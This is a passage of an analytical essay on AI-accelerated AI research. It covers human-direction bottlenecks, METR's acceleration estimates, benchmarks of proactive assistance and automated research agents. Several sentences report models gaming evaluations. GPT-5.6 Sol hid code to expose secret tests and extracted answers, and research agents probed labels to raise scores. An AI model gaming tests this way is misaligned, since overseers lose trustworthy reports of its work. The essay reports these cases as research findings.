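√*A* / (*hA* + 1 − *h*)

With no human direction, this becomes √*A* and rises forever. With 5% human direction, it peaks at about 2.3 times the starting rate, when efficiency has improved 19-fold, and then falls. With 1%, it peaks at about 5 times the starting rate. Three years of ordinary progress would take about 16 months at the 5% peak and about 7 months at the 1% peak. Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of progress taking months, and only the 1% peak looks much like that.

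This is the strongest argument in these models that an explosion might need AI to take over direction, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If *r* is 1, any fixed share of direction slows progress from the beginning, and request prediction only delays the slowdown. If AI gets faster for other reasons, such as new chips, progress could be much quicker with the director still in place. The time saved could also come from broad goals or an AI with its own research judgement, without predicting anyone's requests.

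### Other things that hold research up

An AI laboratory also has to wait for experiments. Suppose that in the first project, experiments that AI can't shorten took 20 of the original 100 days, direction took 5, and AI did the remaining 75 days of work 50 times faster. The speed-up drops from 14.5 to about 3.8. If request prediction handles four fifths of the direction, the speed-up rises only to about 4.4.

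It is unclear how closely this resembles a real laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. But using that much computing on experiments doesn't show that the laboratory couldn't use better ideas or more researchers instead. One attempt to measure how well researchers and computing power can substitute for each other was inconclusive. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs, so a laboratory might discover them faster than it could buy the chips to use them.

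AI may also help with only some parts of training a model. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where training requires two processes and AI improves only the second. As the second gets cheaper, the first accounts for nearly all of the cost, and further help makes little difference. They call this a growth spurt. The same thing happens when an algorithm is near its limit. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

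They expect the biggest boosts where results are easy to check, as they are in many specified tasks. An AI that excels only at these tasks could produce a spurt of progress that ends when the easy gains run out. Progress might also continue, because an AI searching for better benchmark scores could find a method with much wider uses, such as one that lets models learn from far less data.

Their model also separates the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the wider economy. The condition for accelerating algorithmic progress includes only the narrow capabilities. Knowing that a customer probably wants a refund, or that a student needs flashcards, is a broad capability, so in this model an AI could be poor at such things for years without weakening the loop.

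### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of people, the stock of chips and other outside inputs stop growing. People can still be involved under this definition. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, a stricter meaning than the usual one.

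In their model, the loop accelerates if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the returns to research, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from more efficient algorithms.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Estimates from before coding agents became widespread suggest that algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research were both roughly tripling each year, so they set the returns at 1. Past data on training runs suggest that one more point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency. With returns of 1, this takes about 15% more research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

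To estimate how much each point of AI capability actually raises productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers little or no benefit at the start of the period. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be strengthening.

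The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge, and faster engineers don't speed up research in the same proportion. Both points suggest a weaker loop, but the threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate they list is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. In their formula, that raises the returns to about 2.1 and cuts the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But if research inputs have been growing faster than they assume, as OpenAI's recent surge in computing for AI coding suggests, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

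The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for settling the question. Two of the paper's authors study AI capabilities at the nonprofit METR. In a research note (METR, 2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, 9% and 15%, imply a much smaller gap, of less than a factor of two. The difference between the two estimates is a reason for caution about both.

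Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. By the formula for runs, an AI with that success rate would average about six such tasks before it needed help, which is work that would take a person at most an hour and a half. Fully autonomous self-improvement would require reliable work over weeks or months, and Naam reasonably concludes that these systems were not close to that.

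This is weaker evidence against an explosion under human direction, because the success rate alone doesn't show how long a person needs to put the AI back on track. If she needs two minutes, interruptions every six tasks may reduce the gain in speed very little, but if she needs a day to work out what went wrong, they could eliminate most of it.

### Acceleration without good research judgement

Anthropic's more optimistic argument concerns this kind of human-directed research. Anthropic points out that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. In Anthropic's conservative reading, acceleration compounds even without good research judgement from Claude. People spend most of their time setting direction, which is a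 single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude does the rest.

This division of work fits Amdahl's law well. A director who spends 72% of her time on what used to be 5% of the work is in the position Anthropic describes, and the work gets done 14.5 times as fast. A series of modest improvements, chosen by people and carried out by AI, could also plausibly add up to a great deal.

"Compounding" is harder to justify. If direction stays at 5% of the work, better models can only bring the speed-up closer to 20. Anthropic also imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Under Amdahl's law, direction would have to fall below 1% of the work for the first and below 0.1% for the second. People would have to keep handing over more of the direction, even if Claude's judgement never became good.

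They could do this by giving broader goals, or by letting AI predict routine instructions or check more of the results. Anthropic already has Claude review proposed changes to its code. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but people still have a lot to check. A company could also spend its extra revenue on chips and more researchers. Part of the acceleration would then come from growth in the inputs that Cunningham and colleagues hold fixed.

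*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 summary of the debate, includes Naam's argument that AI progress had shown no sign of accelerating. That argument now looks weaker. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Human researchers remain in control, and AI contributes mostly as a research assistant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

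The evidence has large gaps. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may be right, but outsiders still can't check the central claim. Still, the estimate weakens the argument that AI must direct research before it can noticeably speed up AI progress.

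An AI system provides threefold labour acceleration if it is as useful to a company as having all its employees work three times as fast. Research progress speeds up by less than that, because the faster employees still have to share the same chips. A system could reach a given level of labour acceleration by predicting requests, by taking broad goals or by carrying out exact instructions very quickly.

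The scale can also miss some speedups because it counts only work that employees would otherwise do. An AI might speed up progress mainly by mass-producing training exercises that nobody would have written by hand. It could rate poorly as a substitute for researchers and still start a fast feedback loop while repeating the same kind of specified task.

At least one forecast of overall progress has been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the 1.9 estimate, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

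Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect on their own work. According to The Indian Express, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The estimates came from interviews and informal polls, and the model was newer than much of the progress that METR measured, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If both were right, Amdahl's law would imply that a little over half of the original research process hadn't sped up at all. Some of that time may be spent on human direction and some on waiting for experiments to finish. Request prediction could shorten only the time spent on human direction.

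## Tests of whether models anticipate what a user needs

Request prediction saves a research director time only if the predictions are good, and in the earlier formula most of the gain came from the last few points of accuracy. Measuring how well AI models anticipate people is harder than measuring how well they do arithmetic, because a test needs an answer key and the person hasn't said what she wants. Some researchers ask people which offers of help they would accept. Others record what users went on to ask, or hide a need in an invented situation and check whether the model finds it. These methods measure different abilities, so a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

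### Learning which offers people accept

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early example, ProactiveBench, which includes both a test and training data for models that watch what someone does on a computer. After each event, the model either suggests a task or stays silent. For instance, if John sends an email proposing a meeting, the model might offer to schedule it.

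1. Monitoring software recorded people's keyboard and mouse activity, the web pages they visited and the programs they used. A language model turned these records into short descriptions of events.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used the descriptions as examples to invent new scenes of coding, writing and daily life. It also played a user who worked through each scene.
3. For one set of events, nine language models suggested tasks, and the researchers kept the five suggestions that were most alike. Three people then accepted or rejected each suggestion, or marked the event as one where the user needed no help. The majority decided.
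4. The researchers trained a small model on 1,640 of these verdicts so that it could predict new ones. Such a model is called a reward model, because its scores can stand in for human approval.
5. They ran the simulation at scale, with a simulated user accepting or rejecting each suggestion, and collected 6,790 events.
6. They trained two small models on these events, so that the models would learn both what to suggest and when to stay quiet.

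The reward model matched people's judgments about offers of help in about 92% of 120 test cases. GPT-4o, in the same role, matched them in only about 51% and approved every offer that people had considered unnecessary, so a capable model can still fail to recognize when help is unwelcome.

Lu and colleagues then tested the trained models on 233 events from real users, with the reward model as the judge. The best, a version of Qwen2 7B, had an F1 score of 66.47%, which combines the share of offers that users accept with the share of needs that the model meets. It met every need, but users would have rejected half of its offers. Its other scores imply that it made an offer after about 98% of events, so it had hardly learned to stay quiet.

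Claude 3 Sonnet had the opposite problem, meeting only 27% of needs. Its F1 score was less than half as high, but it made the right decision slightly more often overall (52.4% of the time, compared with 50.7%). Which model is the better assistant depends on how much the user minds interruptions.

Training reduced the share of offers that were unwanted from 62% to 50% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o also did better when it could show three suggestions at once, although this gave it three chances to be right. When GPT-4o received the reward model's feedback before making an offer, its unwanted offers fell from 52% to 45%, but the share of needs it met fell from 98% to 57%.

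ProactiveBench mainly measures unprompted action rather than request prediction, because people can accept an offer they would never have thought to ask for. Lu and colleagues nonetheless describe the model's job as predicting tasks that users might assign.

### Guessing the next request

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing request prediction, using records of real work. Software on volunteers' computers took a screenshot every second, totaling more than 500 hours of recording. The resulting 28,528 events include 7,222 in which the volunteers used a language model, so the researchers knew when people had asked for help and what they had asked.

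A model sees the user's previous five minutes of activity and predicts whether she needs help at that moment. If so, it also predicts what she will ask. Tang and colleagues compare this prediction with her actual query, both by category (such as looking up information or writing code) and by meaning. For cases without a request, they chose moments that resembled those before a request, so that a model couldn't do well just by detecting that someone had left her desk.

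Without extra training, the best model got the timing right 64.4% of the time. Most models had F1 scores between 65% and 71%. The reported scores imply that users asked for help at about half of the test moments, so an assistant that always predicted a request would have scored about 67%, which is in the same range.

The models did worse at guessing the request itself. The best model chose the right category 38.2% of the time. If an AI with that success rate kept working from predicted instructions while its user was away, it would average about 0.6 correct guesses before its first miss. Even a guess in the right category could be far from the actual request, since a category like "write code" covers many different requests.

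Training on 741 real examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 57.3% to 74.0% on timing and from 32.3% to 42.1% on the category of request. Training on the same number of invented examples raised its timing score only to 62.1%.

One reason may be that people ask for help in bursts. A student might put six questions to an AI in ten minutes and then none all afternoon. Tang and colleagues measure this with

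*B* = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. *B* is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 as requests become more clustered. It was 0.787 for the volunteers, which means that the standard deviation was about 8.4 times the average gap. When a language model decided at which of the same moments to ask for help, *B* was only 0.166. A model that learns from simulated users may therefore learn a rhythm of work that real people don't have.

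Tang and colleagues also gave models a structured record of each user's long-term habits, which raised average accuracy at predicting the category of a user's request from 31.2% to 39.6%. A research laboratory could go further, because it might have months of a director's instructions on a single project. At least until an experiment produced a surprising result, the director's next instruction might be much easier to predict than the requests of the volunteers, who were mostly students using their computers for many different things. The test didn't include the strongest models of early 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to the best that AI could do.

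### When an offer is worth the interruption

A model that predicts a need still has to decide whether to mention it. Suppose the chance that a person wants the help is *p*. If she does, the offer gives her a benefit *b*, and if she doesn't, it costs her *c*. The assistant should speak up when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*

Rearranging this gives a minimum probability:

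*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose offering a student flashcards would save her 20 minutes if she wants them and waste two minutes if she doesn't. The assistant should offer them if the chance that she wants them is above 9%. If she is halfway through a difficult proof and would need 15 minutes to recover her train of thought after an unwanted offer, the chance must be above 43%. The same prediction can therefore justify an offer at one moment but not at another.

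The benefit here is how much better off she is than if the assistant had stayed silent, which may be very little if she would have asked for the flashcards a minute later anyway. The harm also depends on what the assistant does. Sending her teacher an email she didn't want sent could be embarrassing, while offering to send it would only be a minor nuisance.

Users would have rejected about half of the offers made by the best model on ProactiveBench, so by this rule it was worth having only if a wanted offer helped at least as much as an unwanted one annoyed. The balance could be worse in everyday use. On ProAgentBench, the model with the best timing score was right 61% of the times it intervened, in a test where users wanted help at about half the moments. If they had wanted help at only a quarter of the moments, and the model had made errors at the same rates, only about a third of its interventions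 would have been right. An offer would then need to help at least twice as much as an unwanted one annoyed. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because Tang and colleagues deliberately chose moments when it was hard to recognise that users did not want help.

Models are often overeager. For example, models that use a person's chat messages to maintain her schedule tend to act too often, and they struggle when somebody cancels a plan.

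A wrong guess matters less in AI research than in a phone assistant. An AI can start a laboratory director's next experiment while she is thinking, without interrupting her. If the guess is wrong, the laboratory loses some computing time and she may never notice. If a right guess saves the laboratory $45 and a wrong one wastes $5 of computing, the experiment is worth starting whenever the guess has more than a 10% chance of being right. That threshold would be much higher if chips were scarce, because the wrong experiment would delay a better one. It would also be higher if the AI built ten more experiments on the result.

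### Needs that nobody has stated

Invented situations make it easier to test whether a model can infer what a person needs, because the researchers can decide the need in advance. In *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 such situations for a test called PROBE. Each contains about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents belonging to an imaginary employee. The documents include evidence of a problem, often spread over several of them.

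The model also receives a description of the employee's job, colleagues and priorities. It has to find the relevant documents, describe the problem, choose one of about 25 actions and fill in its details. If a client's paperwork is missing, for example, the right action might be to send a junior colleague a reminder, while a plausible but wrong one would be to complain to a manager.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with an average score of 0.40 out of 1 for the action. They usually failed at the diagnosis. Pasternak and colleagues analysed the errors of five models and found that in 65% to 85% of failed diagnoses, the model identified the wrong root cause. In many, it blamed the wrong person. When a model made the right diagnosis but still failed, it had chosen the wrong action only about a tenth of the time. More often, it had left out an important detail or got one wrong.

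Three people who tried a much shorter version, with the irrelevant documents removed, averaged 0.67 for the action. This suggests the problems had reasonably clear answers, though it doesn't show how well people would do with all 80 documents. The test also gives models the large hint that there is a problem to find. A real assistant would first have to decide whether to look. Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge that the question of when to act remains unsolved.

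*π-BENCH* (2026) tests whether models can work out one person's needs over a long period. It has five simulated users, including a researcher, a pharmacist and a law trainee, and each of them brings the assistant 20 tasks in separate sessions. The users leave out some of what they want, and the test contains 524 of these hidden needs in total. A model gets credit for meeting a need without being told about it, or for asking a question that brings it out:

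proactivity = (needs met unprompted + needs brought out by a question) / all hidden needs

The simulated user eventually states any need the model has missed. A separate completeness score measures how much of the required work the model has done by the end.

In one task, the researcher has a list of papers accepted by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. She asks the assistant to organise several that relate to "my research theme", without saying what the theme is. In earlier sessions she was interested in AI agents that use images as part of their reasoning. She liked short lists, and she wanted links and advice on how to follow up each paper. The task has six hidden needs:

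1. The papers should fit her theme.
2. There should be about five of them.
3. Each should have an introduction and a summary of its main technical points.
4. Each should have a link to its page on the conference's review site.
5. Each should have a link to its code, or a note that no public code exists.
6. The assistant should say whether each paper is worth following up, and how.

Claude Opus 4.6 found the theme in its memory and started filtering the papers. The researcher had to tell it that she wanted about five. In its next reply, it included the summaries and both sets of links without being asked, but she had to ask for the advice on following up. Claude met four of the six needs, so its proactivity score was 67%.

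Kimi K2.5, an open model, asked the simulated user what her theme was. She ended up stating all six needs, one message at a time, and the model scored zero. It also chose the wrong papers. The zero seems slightly harsh, because a focused question like Kimi's about the theme is supposed to earn credit. But GPT-5.4, which played the user, recorded the theme as something she had to supply. Such disputes may be rare, since human experts disagreed with only about 1.5% of these decisions in a sample of sessions.

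The researcher had already given Claude much of the information it anticipated in this task. Memory also mattered in *π-BENCH*, which tested three models with earlier related sessions removed. Their proactivity on the final tasks fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points, while completeness fell by only 2.5. GPT-5.4's proactivity fell the most, from 78.5% to 64.9%. The models still met or asked about most of the hidden needs without those sessions, so remembering past conversations can't explain the whole score.

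Over all 100 tasks, GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, at 67.0%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 65.5%. Kimi K2.5 scored 43.1%, but its completeness score of 61.6% was close to GPT-5.4's 65.6%, so it could do nearly as much of the work once the user had explained everything. In a laboratory, a model like this would take up more of the director's time but wouldn't necessarily make the finished research much worse.

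The models seldom asked questions. Their questions revealed 8% to 12% of the hidden needs, depending on the model. A developer might improve on this fairly easily, because a model can ask a good question without having the answer.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a different test from ProactiveBench, examines whether models notice needs in conversation that follow from the user's situation and have little to do with personal taste. The researchers generated 198 dialogues in which one AI planned what the user would reveal and another wrote the user's messages. At 624 points in these dialogues, the planning AI wrote marking criteria before the assistant replied. The researchers then gave 16 models the same conversations up to each point and graded their replies.

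Near the start of a conversation, a model has to draw a conclusion from one detail. If a user preparing a design review mentions that the coordinator is away this week, a good reply warns her about the effect on the schedule. Later, the model has to combine several details. At the end, when the user signals that the task is finished, the model has to add something useful and specific. When one user says she will load her hatchback for an event after work, a good reply suggests packing in reverse order so that the things she needs first come out first, while wishing her a safe drive gets no credit.

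Harfi and colleagues call this last part Recovery, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of its tests. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 37.2%. Qwen3.5-397B had the highest score of any model on the tests near the start of conversations, 72.9%, but passed only 17.0% of the Recovery tests.

The low scores may reflect how developers train models to behave more than what the models can do. Harfi and colleagues showed a model the Recovery criteria and asked people to compare its replies with its usual ones. Leaving out ties, people preferred the replies written with the criteria in 80% of 144 comparisons. So the model could write more useful endings when given the criteria. But comparing two replies doesn't show whether people would want such endings regularly, since a tip about packing the car may be welcome once but tiresome at the end of every conversation.

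### What to train on

A developer who wants a model to write better code can run the code and reward the model when the code passes its tests. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent for anticipation. Each anticipation test in the table could be turned into a reward, but a model could learn to earn that reward in ways that nobody wants. The last column gives a plausible example for each test.

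| Test | What earns credit | What a model might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | An offer that people would probably accept | To make easy offers that save little time |
| Tang and colleagues | A match with what the user really asked, and when | To copy her habits, including the bad ones |
| Pasternak and colleagues | Finding the hidden problem and choosing the approved action | To see a problem in every inbox |
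| *π-BENCH* | Meeting or asking about a preference before the user states it | To cover every possible preference in one long reply |
| Harfi and colleagues | Meeting criteria that another AI wrote in advance | To give advice whenever someone says goodbye |

A better reward is hard to find because, under the intervention rule, a developer would need to know how much each offer helped and how much harm each interruption did. People can click "accept" or "reject", but a click doesn't show whether the help saved two minutes or two hours. If the assistant stays silent, there is nothing to click, and the developer may never learn that it missed a chance to help.

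Records of real requests have a similar gap. If a volunteer in Tang and colleagues' data was struggling with a spreadsheet but didn't ask an AI about it, an offer to help would count as a mistake, even though she might have been glad to get it.

People also disagree about what counts as a need. In one case from Lu and colleagues, a user adding a payment system to a program searched for an authentication tutorial. GPT-4o stayed silent because the user seemed to be making steady progress, while one of the trained models offered to summarise the search results. Lu and colleagues treat the silence as a failure, but a programmer who likes to read the documentation herself might prefer not to be interrupted.

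Training can still help. ProactiveBench's reward model learned to recognise unwanted offers far better than GPT-4o did, and training on 741 real examples considerably improved the timing of Llama's help. A company with millions of users could collect much more data and learn separate thresholds for different people. It would still have to decide whether to reward help that users accept at the time or help that they are glad of a month later.

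The choice might be easier in a research laboratory, because it can eventually check whether an experiment was useful. But rewarding useful experiments would train research judgement rather than the ability to anticipate what a user needs.

### Whether anticipation comes with general ability

If models get better at anticipating people just by becoming more capable, developers may not need to solve the reward problem first. Harfi and colleagues compared the 16 models' anticipation scores with their scores on six standard benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship.

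The average correlation with the standard benchmarks was 0.80 for conclusions from a single detail and 0.86 for conclusions from several details. The standard benchmarks correlate with one another at about the same level, 0.83 on average. For Recovery, the average was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.71), which means that one score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

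Models with more general ability also seem to be better at noticing what a detail implies. Larger models and better training could improve both, so this doesn't show that noticing implications contributes to general ability. Volunteering help at the end of a task is less closely correlated with general ability, which fits the idea that it depends partly on how developers want their models to behave.

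Kimi K2.6 is the most informative model for the question of an intelligence explosion. Harfi and colleagues report that it is competitive with GPT-5.5 on two coding benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark, but it passed only 7.4% of the Recovery tests, about a fifth as many as GPT-5.5. A model can evidently be very good at specified technical tasks without tending to offer people what they might need next. If those technical skills are what speed up AI research, low anticipation scores are little reason to worry less about an explosion.

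The tests involve little AI research. In *π-BENCH*, only 11 of the 100 tasks concern it directly, through work such as sorting new papers, putting experimental results into tables and replying to reviewers. Models had difficulty anticipating the user's needs in these tasks. The best proactivity score was 49% for tasks about following new research and 62% for tasks about experiments and reviews, compared with 93% for some drug design tasks. Many of the hidden needs in drug design came from scientific constraints that a model could work out, such as the need to separate known facts from assumptions. In the AI research tasks, the hidden needs had more to do with the researcher's own interests and how she liked her results presented.

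Deciding which papers are worth following up is the part of these tasks closest to research judgement. But the answer key is the researcher's preferences, and nobody checks whether following up the papers leads to a discovery. Anthropic's comparison of next research steps is more relevant because its judge could see how the work turned out.

All of the models in these tests came out before mid-2026, and some are much older. Newer models may well do better, particularly at inferring needs in ways that improve with general ability. The scores are therefore weak evidence that AI can't anticipate people's needs well enough to speed up research. They are stronger evidence that a model can be much better at technical work than at anticipating needs, as Kimi K2.6 was.

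## Experiments that give AI an open research problem

Tests of anticipation contain little AI research, but other experiments give AI a whole research problem. In some, a person chose the goal and how to score it, and the AI only had to find a way to raise the score. In others, the AI received an open question and experts judged its answer. A research loop without people would also have to handle open questions, unless fixed scoring turns out to be enough.

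### Raising a fixed score

Anthropic's training-code test is barely open-ended. Claude tries to make training code run faster by repeatedly rewriting, running and timing it. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3x to about 52x in under a year. Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative than the size of the speedup, because every model takes the same test.

The timer makes this kind of research much easier. Claude can try a hundred bad ideas without working out why they are bad, because the timer immediately shows that they don't work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many other experiments with automatic scoring. In one, the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat the human baseline in a contest to train a small language model quickly. In another, the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify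 their own code, and the system keeps new versions according to their scores on two coding benchmarks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself without an abstract goal. People chose the benchmarks, the system keeps agents based on their scores, and the process doesn't require an understanding of why better coding agents would be useful. But some parts of the search never change, so the system improves only part of itself, and only at what the two benchmarks measure.

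### How long a task AI can finish

METR combines many tasks with fixed goals into one measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the definition. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time, where "length" means how long a human expert takes. The AI itself may need only a fraction of that time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation:

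1. People do a set of software tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.

If *t* is the human time, *H* is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half. If β were 1 and *H* were 40 hours, the AI would succeed at 80% of ten-hour tasks and about 29% of hundred-hour tasks.

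Anthropic gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks were too short to measure more. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times, so the working-week figure is probably rougher than the 12-hour one.

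Cheating makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. On one task, the model hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. A fixed score can substitute for the goal only as long as the AI can't raise the score by cheating.

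Even an honest score leaves out much of what makes research open, because someone has already turned each task into a problem with a recognisable solution. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring therefore selects clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work. OpenAI's figures on its own research give his argument some support. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. On METR's curve, an AI with a horizon of a working week should complete well over half of tasks of four to eight hours. The gap shows that METR's measurements are a poor guide to success on a laboratory's everyday research, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because the two sets of tasks differ and OpenAI's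 staff may hand over harder work as models improve.

METR also uses less clear-cut tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included a dataset of conceptual arguments and a low-budget version of the model-training contest (METR, 2026). Faisal reports that the models in the November update still did worse than people on work that needs judgement.

### Months of work that checks itself

Software can be very large and still be easy to check. In early 2026, an AI safety researcher spent an hour or two writing instructions for each of two big software projects, then left AI agents to work on them. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code was low quality. The researcher estimated that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas was around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks.

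An agent can write a set of tests for such a project and then work through the failures. If it makes a bad decision, a test fails and the next attempt can fix it. The agents in these projects often set poor priorities and sometimes stopped too early, but these mistakes didn't ruin the projects because there was always another failing test to work on.

The same system did much worse on an AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised. It made about as much progress as an expert would make in perhaps a few days to just over a week. It was poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

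A good objection to counting the software projects as year-long tasks is that a large team of people who knew almost nothing about the whole project could probably do them too. Each person would pick a failing test, look up how the program should behave, fix the fault and leave after a few days. On this view, the agents don't need to remember a plan for months, because the tests record the goal, like the notebook in the reply to Soares. Such a team could still get a great deal done, but someone has to be able to write the tests.

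### Leaving the method open

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI an open problem in AI safety but kept a fixed way of scoring the results. The problem is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. In the main experiment, a small model judged which of two chatbot replies was better and made many mistakes. A larger model then had to learn from those judgements without copying the mistakes.

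The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (result − weak teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − weak teacher's result)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the larger model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, a method that gets the larger model to 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days. They proposed their own methods, designed their own experiments and posted their findings on a shared forum. They recovered 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Two of the human authors spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23%.

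The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers tuned four methods from earlier papers, whereas the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were gradually practicing on the test itself. Some exploited this by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the researchers caught and disqualified the entries that gamed the test.

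The results also transferred unevenly. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one simple version, so a better attempt might succeed. Still, although the AI nearly solved the problem on small models, it hasn't yet helped to build its successor.

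People also chose the problem, picking it because it suited automation. Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems don't have a single objective measure of success. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to move from proposing ideas to designing tests that agents can optimise without gaming them. Designing those tests takes much of the research judgement that the fixed score had made unnecessary.

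### How much direction the agents need

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's false belief. For each, people chose three to five benchmarks. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for training methods that would improve the scores without making the model less capable.

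A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that it closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero, while one that closed half the distance on all three would score 50%. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test.

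The best methods closed from 26% of the distance (for sycophancy) to 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a task). They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is more encouraging than the April result, although even the larger models were small compared with commercial ones.

Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem. The highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the method is. Chen and colleagues sensibly don't treat this as a direct contest.

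Their more useful comparison was between 30 searches that started from a human researcher's idea and another 30 in which the agents chose the direction. The table shows the result alongside what Wen and colleagues found when they varied the agents' starting instructions.

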